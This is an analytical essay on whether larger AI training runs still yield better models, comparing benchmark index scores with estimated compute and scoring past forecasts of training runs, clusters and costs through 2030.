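Developers may have used some of their better methods to make models cheaper instead of more capable. Chow estimates that models such as GPT-4o were 4 to 8 times smaller than GPT-4 and performed as well or better. Measurement error may also be a factor. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 121.9, four points below the March version and almost seven below GPT-4o.

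Scores rose by 13.9 points over the next seven months. o1 probably used only about twice GPT-4's compute, so a hundredfold run was not the cause. Reasoning training contributed most, but conventional models had also begun to improve faster. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, a non-reasoning model released six days before o1, scored 135.2. That was 6.4 points above GPT-4o, a little under half of o1's gain.

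Epoch AI's analyses differ on when the faster period began. In one, the index rose about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterwards, although the first reasoning models appeared only in September 2024. The more recent analysis fits separate lines to conventional and reasoning models, which rise 6 and 14 points a year respectively. In September 2024, the reasoning line was already almost 5 points higher, equal to about nine months of progress at the conventional models' rate.

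Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested this more formally on four measures. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier scores and checked how well each predicted the later ones. On the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics tests, separate lines for reasoning models and other models did best overall, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast. A single straight line did best on the fourth measure, WeirdML, a machine learning test in which models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools.

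The three measures on which progress sped up mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works well. Progress may not have sped up on work that is hard to check, so the ECI data don't rule out a milder claim about stalling.

### What the waiting explanation predicts

If the toy case describes what happened, larger runs were still worthwhile and people only had to wait for them. But people could also use this explanation to excuse a real stall, because they can always say that the next site isn't ready yet.

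The shortage of suitable sites explains the absence of a hundredfold model less convincingly as time passes. A calculation with invented percentages shows why. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50 percent chance that larger runs are still worthwhile. If they are, the chance of seeing a hundredfold model by the end of 2025 was perhaps 10 percent, given how few suitable sites there were. If they aren't, nobody releases one. The absence of such a model by then should lower the probability that larger runs are worthwhile only from 50 to 47 percent. But if the chance of seeing one by the end of 2028 is 90 percent when larger runs are worthwhile, its absence by then should lower the probability from 50 to 9 percent.

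A shortage of hardware already explains a long interval less well than it once did. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2 has a capacity of 1.5 million H100-equivalents. At 35 percent utilisation and with 16-bit numbers, the whole site could complete a training run with 100 times GPT-4's compute in about 47 days.

One can also test the waiting explanation earlier. If it is right, models from larger runs should score about as high as the relation between compute and ability in smaller models implies. This test has to compare scores with compute, whereas Epoch AI's trend lines plot scores against release dates. A model on one of those lines shows that progress has kept its pace, but not what produced it.

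### GPT-4.5 and Grok-3

Chow used eight text-only Llama 3 models, with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, to estimate how well GPT-4.5 should perform. Meta released them within eight months, so he assumed that its methods improved little in that time. He fitted a relation between the models' pretraining compute and their benchmark scores, then extended it to ten times GPT-4's compute. GPT-4.5 performed as well as predicted or better. He got very similar results when he started from GPT-4 and assumed that better methods made compute four times as effective each year.

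The ECI allows a rougher version of the test, starting from Llama 3.1 405B. The table gives predictions at the average rate for the three versions (8 points per tenfold increase in compute) and at the lower rate between the two largest. The ranges reflect different estimates of each model's compute.

| Model | Estimated compute | Predicted at 8 points | Predicted at 4.6 points | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
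| GPT-4.5 | 2.3e26 to 3.8e26 | 135.2 to 137.0 | 132.6 to 133.6 | 137.6 |
| Grok-3 | 3.5e26 to 4.6e26 | 136.7 to 137.6 | 133.4 to 133.9 | 139.1 |

Both models did slightly better than predicted, which agrees with Chow's result. But the predictions leave out seven months of improvements in methods. If methods improve threefold a year, including those months raises GPT-4.5's predicted score to between 137.5 and 139.3 at the higher rate, so its actual score is only just within the range.

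The assumption that Meta's methods stood still is also doubtful. The 70-billion-parameter model scored 122.6 in April 2024, 125.5 in July and 127.4 in December. That gain of almost five points is about what four times as much compute would produce. The 8-billion-parameter model, however, did not improve between April and July. A reader of Chow's article raised a related objection, that post-training has become more effective and perhaps more focused on the tests people use. Without access to the models before post-training, outsiders can't tell how much pretraining contributed.

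Starting from GPT-4 instead of Llama gives a less favourable result. With 11 to 18 times the compute and two years of algorithmic progress at threefold a year, GPT-4.5 should have scored 142 to 144, but it fell four to six points short. This shortfall depends on which version of GPT-4 is used. Starting from the June 2023 version gives a prediction of about 137 to 139, which matches the actual score.

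The results still count against the claim that larger training runs had stopped producing better models. GPT-4.5 scored eight points more than the last version of GPT-4o, and the two Llama-based predictions were about right. But the results are too imprecise to show that a tenfold increase in compute improved models as much in 2025 as it had before. Google's much cheaper Gemini 2.0 Flash scored less than two points below GPT-4.5, which helps explain why OpenAI's customers were not impressed.

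### Grok 4

Grok 4, which used an estimated 15 to 24 times GPT-4's compute, scored 146.9 on the ECI, almost eight points more than Grok 3. According to xAI, Grok 3 and Grok 4 used the same amount of pretraining compute, so this gain is little evidence about the value of larger-scale pretraining.

Comparisons with other companies' models support the view that progress has stalled. OpenAI's o3 had already scored 147.1 in April 2025, three months before Grok 4, and OpenAI probably built it on a much smaller model. Later in July, the Chinese company Alibaba released a reasoning version of its Qwen3 model that scored about 145. Epoch AI estimates its training compute at 4.8e24 FLOP, about a hundredth of Grok 4's. If each tenfold increase in compute added 8 points, Grok 4 would have scored 16 points higher than Qwen3, but it scored only about two points higher.

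Andrew Lohn suggested that xAI's methods were worse than its rivals', which may be part of the explanation. Alibaba could also copy what had worked for larger developers. Even so, the comparison suggests that in 2025 differences in method could outweigh a hundredfold difference in compute, at least on the tests in the ECI.

### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview and withheld it from the public because it could find and exploit software flaws. Outsiders suspected that it was much larger than the company's Opus models, but Anthropic hasn't published its size or training compute.

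Anthropic measured Mythos Preview on its own version of the ECI, which covers about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. To look for an acceleration, the company drew straight lines through the scores of its best models before and after a chosen date, then divided the later slope by the earlier one. It tried three dates and got ratios between 1.86 and 4.3. The latest date was that of the model just before Mythos Preview, so the second line joined only two models. Mythos Preview's score was also uncertain, because few of the benchmarks were hard enough for it.

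Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, replied that Mythos Preview was "not actually far off trend" on the ECI. He thinks many recent gains come from tools such as code interpreters and from programs that check a model's work, and that larger models contributed less. His first point is consistent with the waiting explanation, which predicts that a larger model will continue the earlier relation between compute and ability. His second point, if correct, would weaken that explanation, because better tools would make a larger training run look more useful than it was.

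When Anthropic addressed whether AI systems had sped up its own research, it said that the gains it could identify came from human research, and it withheld the details as sensitive. Human researchers could have made a very large run possible, found a method that works at any size, or both, so it is unclear from the statement how much the size of the run contributed.

Some indirect evidence suggests that size mattered. By Anthropic's measurements, Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above the company's earlier trend, while Claude Opus 4.7, released nine days later, was only about one point above it. A new method that worked at any size should have helped both models. However, Anthropic may have settled the design of Opus 4.7 before it had such a method, and nobody outside the company knows how the two models differ. At the end of May, Anthropic (2026) concluded that Claude Opus 4.8 still did not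 advance the frontier beyond Mythos Preview.

In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd urges caution about a recent jump in models' performance on tasks they carry out on their own. He calls it a single data point and says it might have come from an unusually large increase in training compute that a developer couldn't repeat. If so, the larger training run worked, but treating the jump as the start of an acceleration would repeat the toy observer's mistake at month 34.

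### GPT-6 Astra

Epoch AI's trend for reasoning models put the frontier at 165.3 on 3 September 2026, the day OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Astra scored 166. Progress had not stalled by then, but this doesn't show that the larger training run was responsible.

Astra's compute was between 19 and 148 times GPT-4's, or roughly 6 to 47 times GPT-5's. If each tenfold increase adds 8 points and algorithms contribute a further threefold gain each year, Astra should have scored 10 to 18 points more than GPT-5, and it scored 16 more. But GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, had already gained 12 of those points, and OpenAI hasn't disclosed Sol's compute either. The predicted range is also so wide that many different scores would have fallen within it.

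OpenAI changed several things at once, and the results differ greatly between subjects. Astra set a record of 170 on Epoch AI's mathematics index, but it scored 164 on the software engineering index, behind Claude Fable 5.1 at 167. A larger pretraining run should improve a model fairly evenly across subjects, so the lead in mathematics may come more from targeted training.

The software around a model can also change its score more than a new model does. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results on a test in which models have to work out unfamiliar environments. Astra's best score was 62.7 percent with the standard setup, in which the model carries forward its own notes, but it reached 99.9 percent with a setup that also preserves its hidden reasoning between requests. Anyone who compared the higher figure with an older model's score from the standard setup would attribute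 to the training run a gain that came from better memory.

OpenAI could probably provide a much cleaner test from models it already sells. It released three versions of GPT-5.6 on the same day, and they scored 161.1, 158.9 and 156.2 on the ECI, but it hasn't published their training compute. If the versions differ mainly in size, comparing their compute with their scores would show how much a larger run adds to a reasoning model, as the three Llama versions did for conventional models.

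## Forecasts of larger training runs and how they fared

After GPT-4 came out, people began to publish forecast dates for larger training runs and the clusters they would use. Many of those dates have now passed. The tables below separate forecasts about a run, or the model it produces, from forecasts about the hardware a developer could train on, because the results differ. "Early" means the forecaster expected something before it happened.

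In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published a table forecasting the largest training clusters up to 2030 in "Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster", chapter IIIa of *Situational Awareness*. Two months later, Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* estimated how large a training run would be feasible by the end of the decade. *AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, follows a fictional developer whose models grow quickly.

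### Runs and models

| Forecaster and date | Claim | Method | Outcome | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many observers, 2023 | GPT-5 as early as November 2023 | Not stated | August 2025, with about 3 times GPT-4's compute | Early by 21 months |
| Dan Hendrycks, April 2024 | GPT-5 unlikely in 2024, because it needs a million H100s for three months | Ten times the compute per half-version | No GPT-5 in 2024 | Right |
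| Dario Amodei, April 2024 | Training costs $1 billion now and $5 billion to $10 billion by 2025 or 2026 | Not stated | Largest public estimate is about $500 million | Early, on public figures |
| A forum writer, 2024 | Growth in GPUs per run slows sharply after GPT-5 (33 percent confident) | Power needed per GPU | GPU numbers barely grew, compute did | Partly right |
| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | A public model trained with 1e27 FLOP by late 2025 | Scenario | No known run of that size before GPT-6 Astra's | Early by about nine months or more |
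| Epoch AI, May 2025 | About 30 models above 1e26 FLOP by the start of 2027 | Extrapolation of past trends | At least five so far | Open, hard to score |
| Epoch AI, September 2025 | GPT-6 probably uses more compute than GPT-4.5 | Post-training gets too expensive to scale alone | OpenAI's largest run | Right |
| Josh You, 2025 | No new pretraining run of 1e27 FLOP until 2027 | Count of OpenAI's chips | Undisclosed | Cannot be scored |

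The people who expected GPT-5 in 2023 were the furthest off. The model was not trained with a hundred times the compute of GPT-4, so those who expected that jump because of its number were wrong about the size as well as the date. Epoch AI thinks the long wait for a model named GPT-5 added to the pressure on OpenAI to release one.

Hendrycks did better by counting chips. A million H100s running for 90 days at 35 percent utilisation would deliver about 130 times GPT-4's compute, so his estimate of the chips needed for a hundredfold run was a little high. But he was right to doubt that OpenAI could do such a run, because it had fewer than half a million H100-equivalents at the end of 2024. He would have been wrong to use the same reasoning a year later, because OpenAI then released GPT-5 without a hundredfold run. Wccftech, which reported his post, expected GPT-4.5 in 2024 instead, but that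 model came out in February 2025.

The same article reports that Amodei put the cost of models in training in April 2024 at $1 billion, which is near the top of Epoch AI's range for GPT-4.5's final run (the middle estimate is $390 million). His other figure, $5 billion to $10 billion, seems less accurate. OpenAI spent about $8 billion on all its R&D compute in 2025 and Anthropic about $4 billion, so a $5 billion run that year would have taken most of OpenAI's budget and exceeded Anthropic's.

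A run of that cost was more realistic in 2026. Suppose OpenAI trained Astra on 100,000 chips for six months and paid 2.5 times the highest hourly price that Epoch AI assumed for an H100 for each chip. The run would have cost about $3.2 billion. Anthropic could perhaps have afforded $5 billion by late 2026, since Epoch AI estimates that it spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter alone. Anthropic hasn't published the cost of its 2026 models, so Amodei may have been right about his own firm.

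The forum writer argued that because large data centres in 2024 drew up to about 100 megawatts of electricity, a run with ten times as many GPUs as GPT-4's would need a bigger site than any in operation. Another tenfold increase would need about 2.5 gigawatts and perhaps four years of construction. After commenters pointed out that developers could train across several sites, the writer added a note that the claim was probably wrong.

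That concession may have been premature. xAI had 100,000 H100s at Colossus when it trained Grok-3, and OpenAI reported a similar number of chips for Astra a year and a half later. Compute could still grow because a Blackwell chip is 2.5 times as fast as an H100. The guess about construction was only slightly too cautious. Epoch AI finds that the record for power at a single site doubles every ten months. At that rate, it will pass 2.5 gigawatts by about mid-2027, roughly three years after the forecast.

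*AI 2027* describes a fictional company that, by late 2025, has released a model trained with 1e27 FLOP and is building data centres for a 1e28 FLOP run. Grok 4, the largest known run at the time, used about 5e26 FLOP. A scenario needn't match its authors' median expectations, so this miss is weaker evidence against their judgement than missing a dated forecast would be.

Epoch AI was right about GPT-6 if Astra was OpenAI's largest run, as the company says. Even the lowest estimate for Astra, 19 times GPT-4's compute, is slightly above the highest for GPT-4.5. Epoch AI also thought training compute would probably return to its earlier growth trend. That has not happened so far, since every estimate for Astra is below the fivefold line.

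### Clusters

| Forecaster and date | Claim | Method | Outcome | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner, June 2024 | 100,000 H100-equivalents in about 2024 | Tenfold growth every two years | Colossus 1, September 2024 | Right |
| Aschenbrenner, June 2024 | 1 million H100-equivalents and 1 gigawatt in about 2026 | Tenfold growth every two years | Colossus 2, mid-2026 | Right |
| Sam Altman, July 2025 | Well over a million GPUs at OpenAI by the end of 2025 | Company plans | About 1.7 million H100-equivalents | Right in H100-equivalents, unclear in chips |
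| Vladimir Nesov, 2025 | A training system of 1e21 FLOP per second in 2026 | Twelvefold growth every two years | Colossus 2 in mid-2026, Abilene around November | Right |
| Epoch AI, November 2025 | Colossus 2 passes a gigawatt in February 2026 and Abilene in July | Satellite images and permits | Both about four months later | Early by four months |
| Lee, December 2025 | Colossus 2 has more than twice Atlanta's capacity by the end of 2026 | Epoch AI's site data | 1.5 million H100-equivalents against 370,000 | Right |

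Aschenbrenner's table is the most impressive of these forecasts, although its calculation is simple. He treated GPT-4's reported 25,000 A100s as about 10,000 H100-equivalents and multiplied that number by ten every two years, his estimate of the growth in training compute. To estimate cost and power, he assumed that an H100 costs $25,000, that chips make up about half the price of a cluster, and that each H100-equivalent needs a kilowatt.

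The row for 2024 was easy to forecast because xAI had already started work on Colossus when he published it, so the real test was the row for 2026. His growth rate gives about 300,000 H100-equivalents in mid-2025, halfway between the two, and according to Epoch AI, Amazon's New Carlisle site reached 300,000 on 23 June 2025. The price also matches. Epoch AI reports that New Carlisle had cost $35 billion when it had about 700,000 H100-equivalents, or $50,000 for each, exactly what his assumptions imply. The forecast was least accurate on power, because the site needed about 1.6 kilowatts per H100-equivalent.

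His forecast was also more accurate than extrapolating from a trend measured later. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* found that the performance of the leading systems had doubled every nine months. Growth at that rate from Colossus 1's first 100,000 H100s gives about 540,000 H100-equivalents by July 2026, roughly half of what Colossus 2 had.

Some of his supporting evidence was weaker than the forecast itself. He cited a rumour of a gigawatt cluster in Kuwait with 1.4 million H100-equivalents, but no Kuwaiti site appears in Epoch AI's list of data centres. He also expected power to be a tighter constraint than chips, as did Epoch AI two months later, but by 2026 the most serious shortage was of chips. The trend could still continue because xAI and others had found quick ways to get power.

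Nesov's forecast used the speed of whole training systems, which he put at 7e18 FLOP per second in 2022, 1e20 in 2024 and 1e21 in 2026. The speed rises fourteenfold and then tenfold, which he rounded to twelvefold every two years, or about 3.5-fold a year. He expected the 2026 system to be Abilene with 400,000 Blackwell chips. Oracle had confirmed delivery of six of the eight buildings by September, so Abilene probably reached his figure just in time. Colossus 2 had reached it a few months earlier.

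Altman's claim is harder to judge because he counted GPUs without naming the type. Epoch AI thought his million probably included old A100s as well as Blackwell chips. Josh You told Transformer that OpenAI might have passed a million well before the end of the year. Epoch AI's later estimate of 1.7 million H100-equivalents makes the claim true in terms of computing power. But if most of that power came from Blackwell chips, the number of GPUs could have been below a million.

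### Why clusters were easier to predict

The cluster forecasts were more accurate than the run forecasts. Their only clear miss was off by four months, compared with 21 months for GPT-5. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because Epoch AI and Lee were forecasting sites already under construction, while the run forecasts often concerned plans that no outsider could see.

Aschenbrenner's success is better evidence, since he forecast the size of the 2026 record two years ahead. A record for the whole industry is more predictable than any single project because if one site is late, another can take its place. Microsoft's Wisconsin site fell far behind schedule, yet the record kept growing because Amazon, Meta and xAI opened large sites in the meantime.

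Forecasting a training run also requires predicting how a company will use its chips. A company that has spent $30 billion on a cluster will almost certainly switch it on, but it can use the chips to serve customers, run experiments or train a much smaller model. OpenAI made that kind of choice with GPT-5, and nobody could have predicted it from a construction schedule.

Nesov's forecast looks less accurate if it is read as a forecast about training runs. Astra's 100,000 chips provide about 2.5e20 FLOP per second, a quarter of what he expected from a system in 2026. Aschenbrenner's forecast for 2026 also looks less accurate when applied to runs. A cluster with a hundred times the capacity of GPT-4's existed that year, but Astra reached a hundred times GPT-4's training compute only on fairly favourable assumptions.

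### Common errors

A model can come out months after its training cluster is completed, though many people treat the two dates as the same. OpenAI had its first 100,000 Blackwell chips working at Abilene on 24 December 2025 and released Astra on 3 September 2026, more than eight months later. If training compute grows fivefold a year, it triples in that time. Readers who take "a million H100-equivalents in 2026" to describe the models released that year will therefore expect far too much from them, even if the cluster opens on time.

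Another error is to assume that the whole cluster, or the whole company, trains one model. Aschenbrenner warned against this himself when he wrote that a developer also needs its cluster for experiments, failed runs and other models. Epoch AI's study of 2030 was more generous to training. It assumed that the leading company might have a third of the power available for AI in American data centres and could devote up to 80 percent of that to one large run. With 30 gigawatts available, the run would get

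30 × 0.33 × 0.8 ≈ 8 gigawatts

By the estimates above, Astra used about 7 percent of OpenAI's chips. Replacing Epoch AI's assumed 80 percent with 7 percent leaves 0.7 gigawatts and makes the run more than ten times smaller. The assumption was legitimate because Epoch AI was calculating what a developer could do, but it is a mistake to quote the result as a prediction of what developers will do.

Extrapolating from a record can give a forecast that is too low or too high. On the day before xAI released Grok-3, the record had grown 2.4-fold since GPT-4, or about 1.6-fold a year. Growth at that rate would have put the record at about 1e26 FLOP by Astra's release. One day later, the record had grown 22-fold since GPT-4, and the same method gave 5.4e27 FLOP, about 50 times as much. The estimates for Astra fall between the two forecasts. A fit through many models is safer, although it is slower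 to show a real change.

People also confuse the cost of a run with the cost of the cluster. Aschenbrenner pointed out that the usual figure of $100 million for GPT-4 covers only the rental value of the chips during training, while building the cluster cost around $500 million. Amodei's forecast of $5 billion to $10 billion for 2026 could refer to either cost. At Epoch AI's estimate of about $30 billion per gigawatt, the part of Abilene that trained Astra was worth roughly $9 billion, so his forecast was accurate if he meant the hardware and probably too high if he meant the run.

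### Forecasts that depend on undisclosed compute

Josh You's forecast would be easy to check if OpenAI published Astra's training compute. At 35 percent utilisation, 100,000 Blackwell chips reach 1e27 FLOP in 66 days with 8-bit numbers or 132 days with 16-bit numbers. Both fit within the three to six months that Astra's training seems to have taken, but nobody outside OpenAI knows how much of that time went to pretraining. If pretraining took half of a five-month run, or about 75 days, these chips would have reached 1e27 FLOP with 8-bit numbers but not with 16-bit numbers, so whether You was right about this model would depend only on the number format.

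Other developers could also have proved him wrong without anyone noticing. Anthropic has not disclosed the compute used to train Claude Mythos Preview, nor has Google for its recent models. You's forecast covered only pretraining, so even a reliable total would not settle whether he was right unless the developer also reported pretraining compute separately.

Epoch AI's forecast of the number of models above 1e26 FLOP has the same problem on a larger scale. It projected about 30 by the start of 2027, with about 10 in a conservative scenario and 80 in an aggressive one. Epoch AI first projected the largest run from investment, chip prices and training time, then spread the other models below it in roughly the proportions seen since 2010.

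Public estimates put at least five models above the threshold: Grok-3, Grok 4, GPT-4.5, Claude Opus 4 and Astra. Epoch AI's rules count a pretrained model and its post-trained versions once, so Grok 4 may not count separately from Grok-3. Four or five is well below even the conservative scenario, but the total is only a minimum, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released several large models without a compute figure. Developers were more open in 2023, yet Epoch AI knew the training compute of only 44 of the 70 notable base models released that year.

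The forecast would be wrong if 30 estimates existed by January and only 10 were above 1e26. But with the present level of secrecy, a low count mainly reflects how much developers disclose.

### Whether 2e29 FLOP is a forecast

Epoch AI concluded in August 2024 that training runs of about 2e29 FLOP would probably be feasible by the end of the decade. That is at least 60 times Astra's compute and 10,000 times GPT-4's, the same increase as from GPT-2 to GPT-4.

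The study estimated separately how large a run each constraint would allow by 2030.

| Constraint | Supply assumed | Largest run, FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 1 to 5 gigawatts | 1e28 to 3e29 |
| Power across several US sites | 2 to 45 gigawatts | 2e28 to 2e30 |
| Chips | 20 million to 400 million H100-equivalents | 1e29 to 5e30 |
| Training data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6e28 to 2e32 |
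| Latency, the minimum time for each training step | Current GPU systems | 3e30 to 1e32 |

Epoch AI estimated the power requirement by comparison with Llama 3.1 405B, which used 27 megawatts during training. A run of 2e29 FLOP would use about 5,000 times as much compute. Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as efficient by 2030, 8-bit numbers to double efficiency again, and runs to last three times as long. Together these reduce the power needed by a factor of 24, so the run would need about 200 times Llama's power, or 6 gigawatts.

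Part of this has gone well. The first gigawatt sites opened in 2026, four years before the deadline. Computing power per watt at the largest sites has also grown about 1.4-fold a year, faster than the 1.28-fold Epoch AI assumed for chips.

The assumed run length is more doubtful. Llama's run took 72 days, so a run three times as long would take 216 days. Completing the same training in 100 days would require about 12 gigawatts. For a single 5-gigawatt campus, the study assumed a run of more than 300 days, longer than the nine months Epoch AI now considers economical.

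To reach 2e29 by the end of 2030, the record would have to grow between 2.6-fold and 4.2-fold a year from Astra, depending on how much compute Astra used. The middle of Astra's range implies about 3.2-fold, which is close to the annual growth since GPT-4 on the same estimate. The target is therefore still within reach if developers can sustain that rate for another four years.

Epoch AI's *What will AI look like in 2030?*, a 2025 report commissioned by Google DeepMind, argued that scaling through 2030 was likely, as well as feasible. That year Epoch AI also published its argument that longer lead times would slow growth. Both can be true, because runs can keep getting larger at a slower rate, but a 2e29 FLOP run by 2030 would require scaling to continue without that slowdown.

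### Open forecasts for 2027 to 2030

| Forecaster | Claim | Due | Observation that would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee | Fairwater Wisconsin can do over 225 GPT-4-sized runs a month | End of 2027 | About 3.6 million H100-equivalents working there |
| Epoch AI | Meta's Hyperion has 3.7 million H100-equivalents | January 2028 | Finished buildings with enough power and cooling |
| Aschenbrenner | A cluster of 10 million H100-equivalents | About 2028 | One site, or linked sites, of that size |
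| Nesov | A training system of 1.2e22 FLOP per second, using 5 gigawatts | 2028, perhaps later | About 12 million H100-equivalents available for one run |
| Epoch AI | Over 200 models above 1e26 FLOP | Start of 2030 | Compute estimates for most large models |
| Epoch AI | A $200 billion cluster for the largest run | 2030 | The hardware cost of the cluster used |
| Epoch AI | A run of 2e29 FLOP is feasible | End of 2030 | Such a run, or a developer with enough power and chips for one |
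| Aschenbrenner | A $1 trillion cluster with 100 million H100-equivalents | About 2030 | Cost and capacity of the largest cluster |

Lee's forecast for Wisconsin is probably too early. Epoch AI now projects that the site will have 890,000 H100-equivalents in February 2027, and that capacity would have to quadruple in the following ten months for Lee to be right.

The forecasts for 2028 are closer. Reaching 10 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2028, from Colossus 2's 1.5 million in November 2026, would take growth of about 2.5-fold a year, which is slower than the recent 3.3-fold. But Epoch AI's site projections reach only 3.7 million by January 2028, so the record would have to grow 2.7-fold during 2028. Nesov's figure is a little harder to reach, though he also gave a delayed alternative of 2.5e22 FLOP per second in 2030. A cluster that opens late in 2028 would produce its first model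 in 2029.

Aschenbrenner's 2030 row includes forecasts of both computing power and electricity use, and the first could prove right even if the second is wrong. He assumed that 100 million H100-equivalents would need 100 gigawatts, over a fifth of US electricity production. If computing power per watt keeps improving 1.4-fold a year, they would need only about 30 gigawatts.

A small prediction market, Mantic's *$1T AI training cluster before 2031?*, stood at 65 percent in February 2026. Under its rules, the total includes the depreciated value of computers, buildings, cooling and networking, but not power plants. Separate sites can count as one cluster if all their computers are training the same model, even if the sites don't combine their corrections to the model at every training step.

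That last condition makes 65 percent look too high. New Carlisle's $35 billion would have to grow about 2.1-fold a year to reach $1 trillion by the end of 2030, which is slightly slower than the record for power at one site has been growing. But the hardware that trained Astra was worth only about $9 billion, so the value of the hardware in a single run would have to triple every year to reach $1 trillion by then.
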